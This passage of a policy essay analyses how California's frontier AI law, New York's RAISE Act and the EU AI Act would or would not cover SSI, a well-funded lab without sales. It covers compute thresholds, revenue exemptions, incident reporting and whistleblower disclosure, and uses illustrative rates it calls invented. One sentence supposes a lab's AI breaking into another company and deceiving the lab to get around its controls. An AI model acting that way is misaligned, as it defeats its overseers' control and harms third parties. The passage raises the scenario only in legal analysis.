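| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Same condition |

Outsiders don't know whether SSI has begun a large enough training run. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The tenfold increase in chips that SSI expects from its deal with Nvidia would cut that to 12 days.

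The second duty in the table is the most relevant to a lab without products, because it concerns systems that only the lab uses, but the revenue test exempts such a lab. The test also applies with a delay. If SSI launched a product in January 2027 and sold $1 billion of it that year, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Under a straight-shot strategy, the lab could make its most important release before it had to publish a safety framework.

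The other duties are narrower than they sound. Letting a few people evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, and many breaches don't count as critical safety incidents. If a lab's AI broke into another company without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic harm, the lab would have to report it only if the model had deceived the lab to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The section that allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of these duties names only large frontier developers.

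New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue. SSI could easily meet that test. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, including its revenue test of $500 million, so the act's main duties, like California's, don't apply to a lab without sales. A revenue test is the first thing to check for when judging whether another state's measure, such as Illinois's SB 315, would cover SSI.

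The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. But its duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. It also generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. SSI could therefore train models above the threshold for years in California or Israel without having to give the EU any documents.

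California legislators knew they were leaving a gap. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies might pose a catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. Revenue is a reasonable guide to the size of most companies, but not of one that has raised $8 billion and sells nothing. A test based on spending or computing power would work better.

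### What silence means under a legal duty

A law that requires every lab to publish its whistleblower policy would make silence rarer and much more damaging. The table compares three situations, again using invented rates and starting from even odds.

| | Careful labs silent | Careless labs silent | Chance a silent lab is careful | Chance a publishing lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 30% | 80% | 27% | 78% |
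| The law applies to the lab | 1% | 10% | 9% | 52% |
| The law exempts the lab | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

When the law applies, almost every lab publishes its policy, so outsiders learn little from whether a particular lab has published. They can still learn from the policy itself, which they would not otherwise have seen. The few labs that stay silent are breaking the law, and most of them are careless.

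An exemption can make silence harder to interpret than it was before the law. Some careful labs that would have published voluntarily may decide that the law has settled what is expected of them, and stay silent. In the last row, their silence makes careless labs' silence look less suspicious. But an exempt lab that publishes anyway looks slightly better than it would have without the law.

Outsiders can draw these conclusions only if they know which row applies. If SSI published nothing under a law with a computing threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was breaking the law or had not yet trained a model above the threshold. A public register of companies above the threshold would solve this without revealing how they trained their models. Where labs report in confidence, as they do to California, only officials can learn from a missing report.

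Required disclosures can also be uninformative. California requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code asks developers to list how and why their frameworks changed. Zhu points out that a developer can satisfy either rule with a general explanation, and proposes requiring developers to list each change and say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. A reader could then treat a missing item as a violation instead of comparing two long documents.

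California's ban on false statements may encourage silence, because a developer that publishes a detailed safety policy gives the state more statements to challenge than one that publishes nothing. The law does exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. SSI's sentence about safety staying ahead could fall under the ban once the company has begun a large enough training run, but the state would first have to establish what the sentence means.
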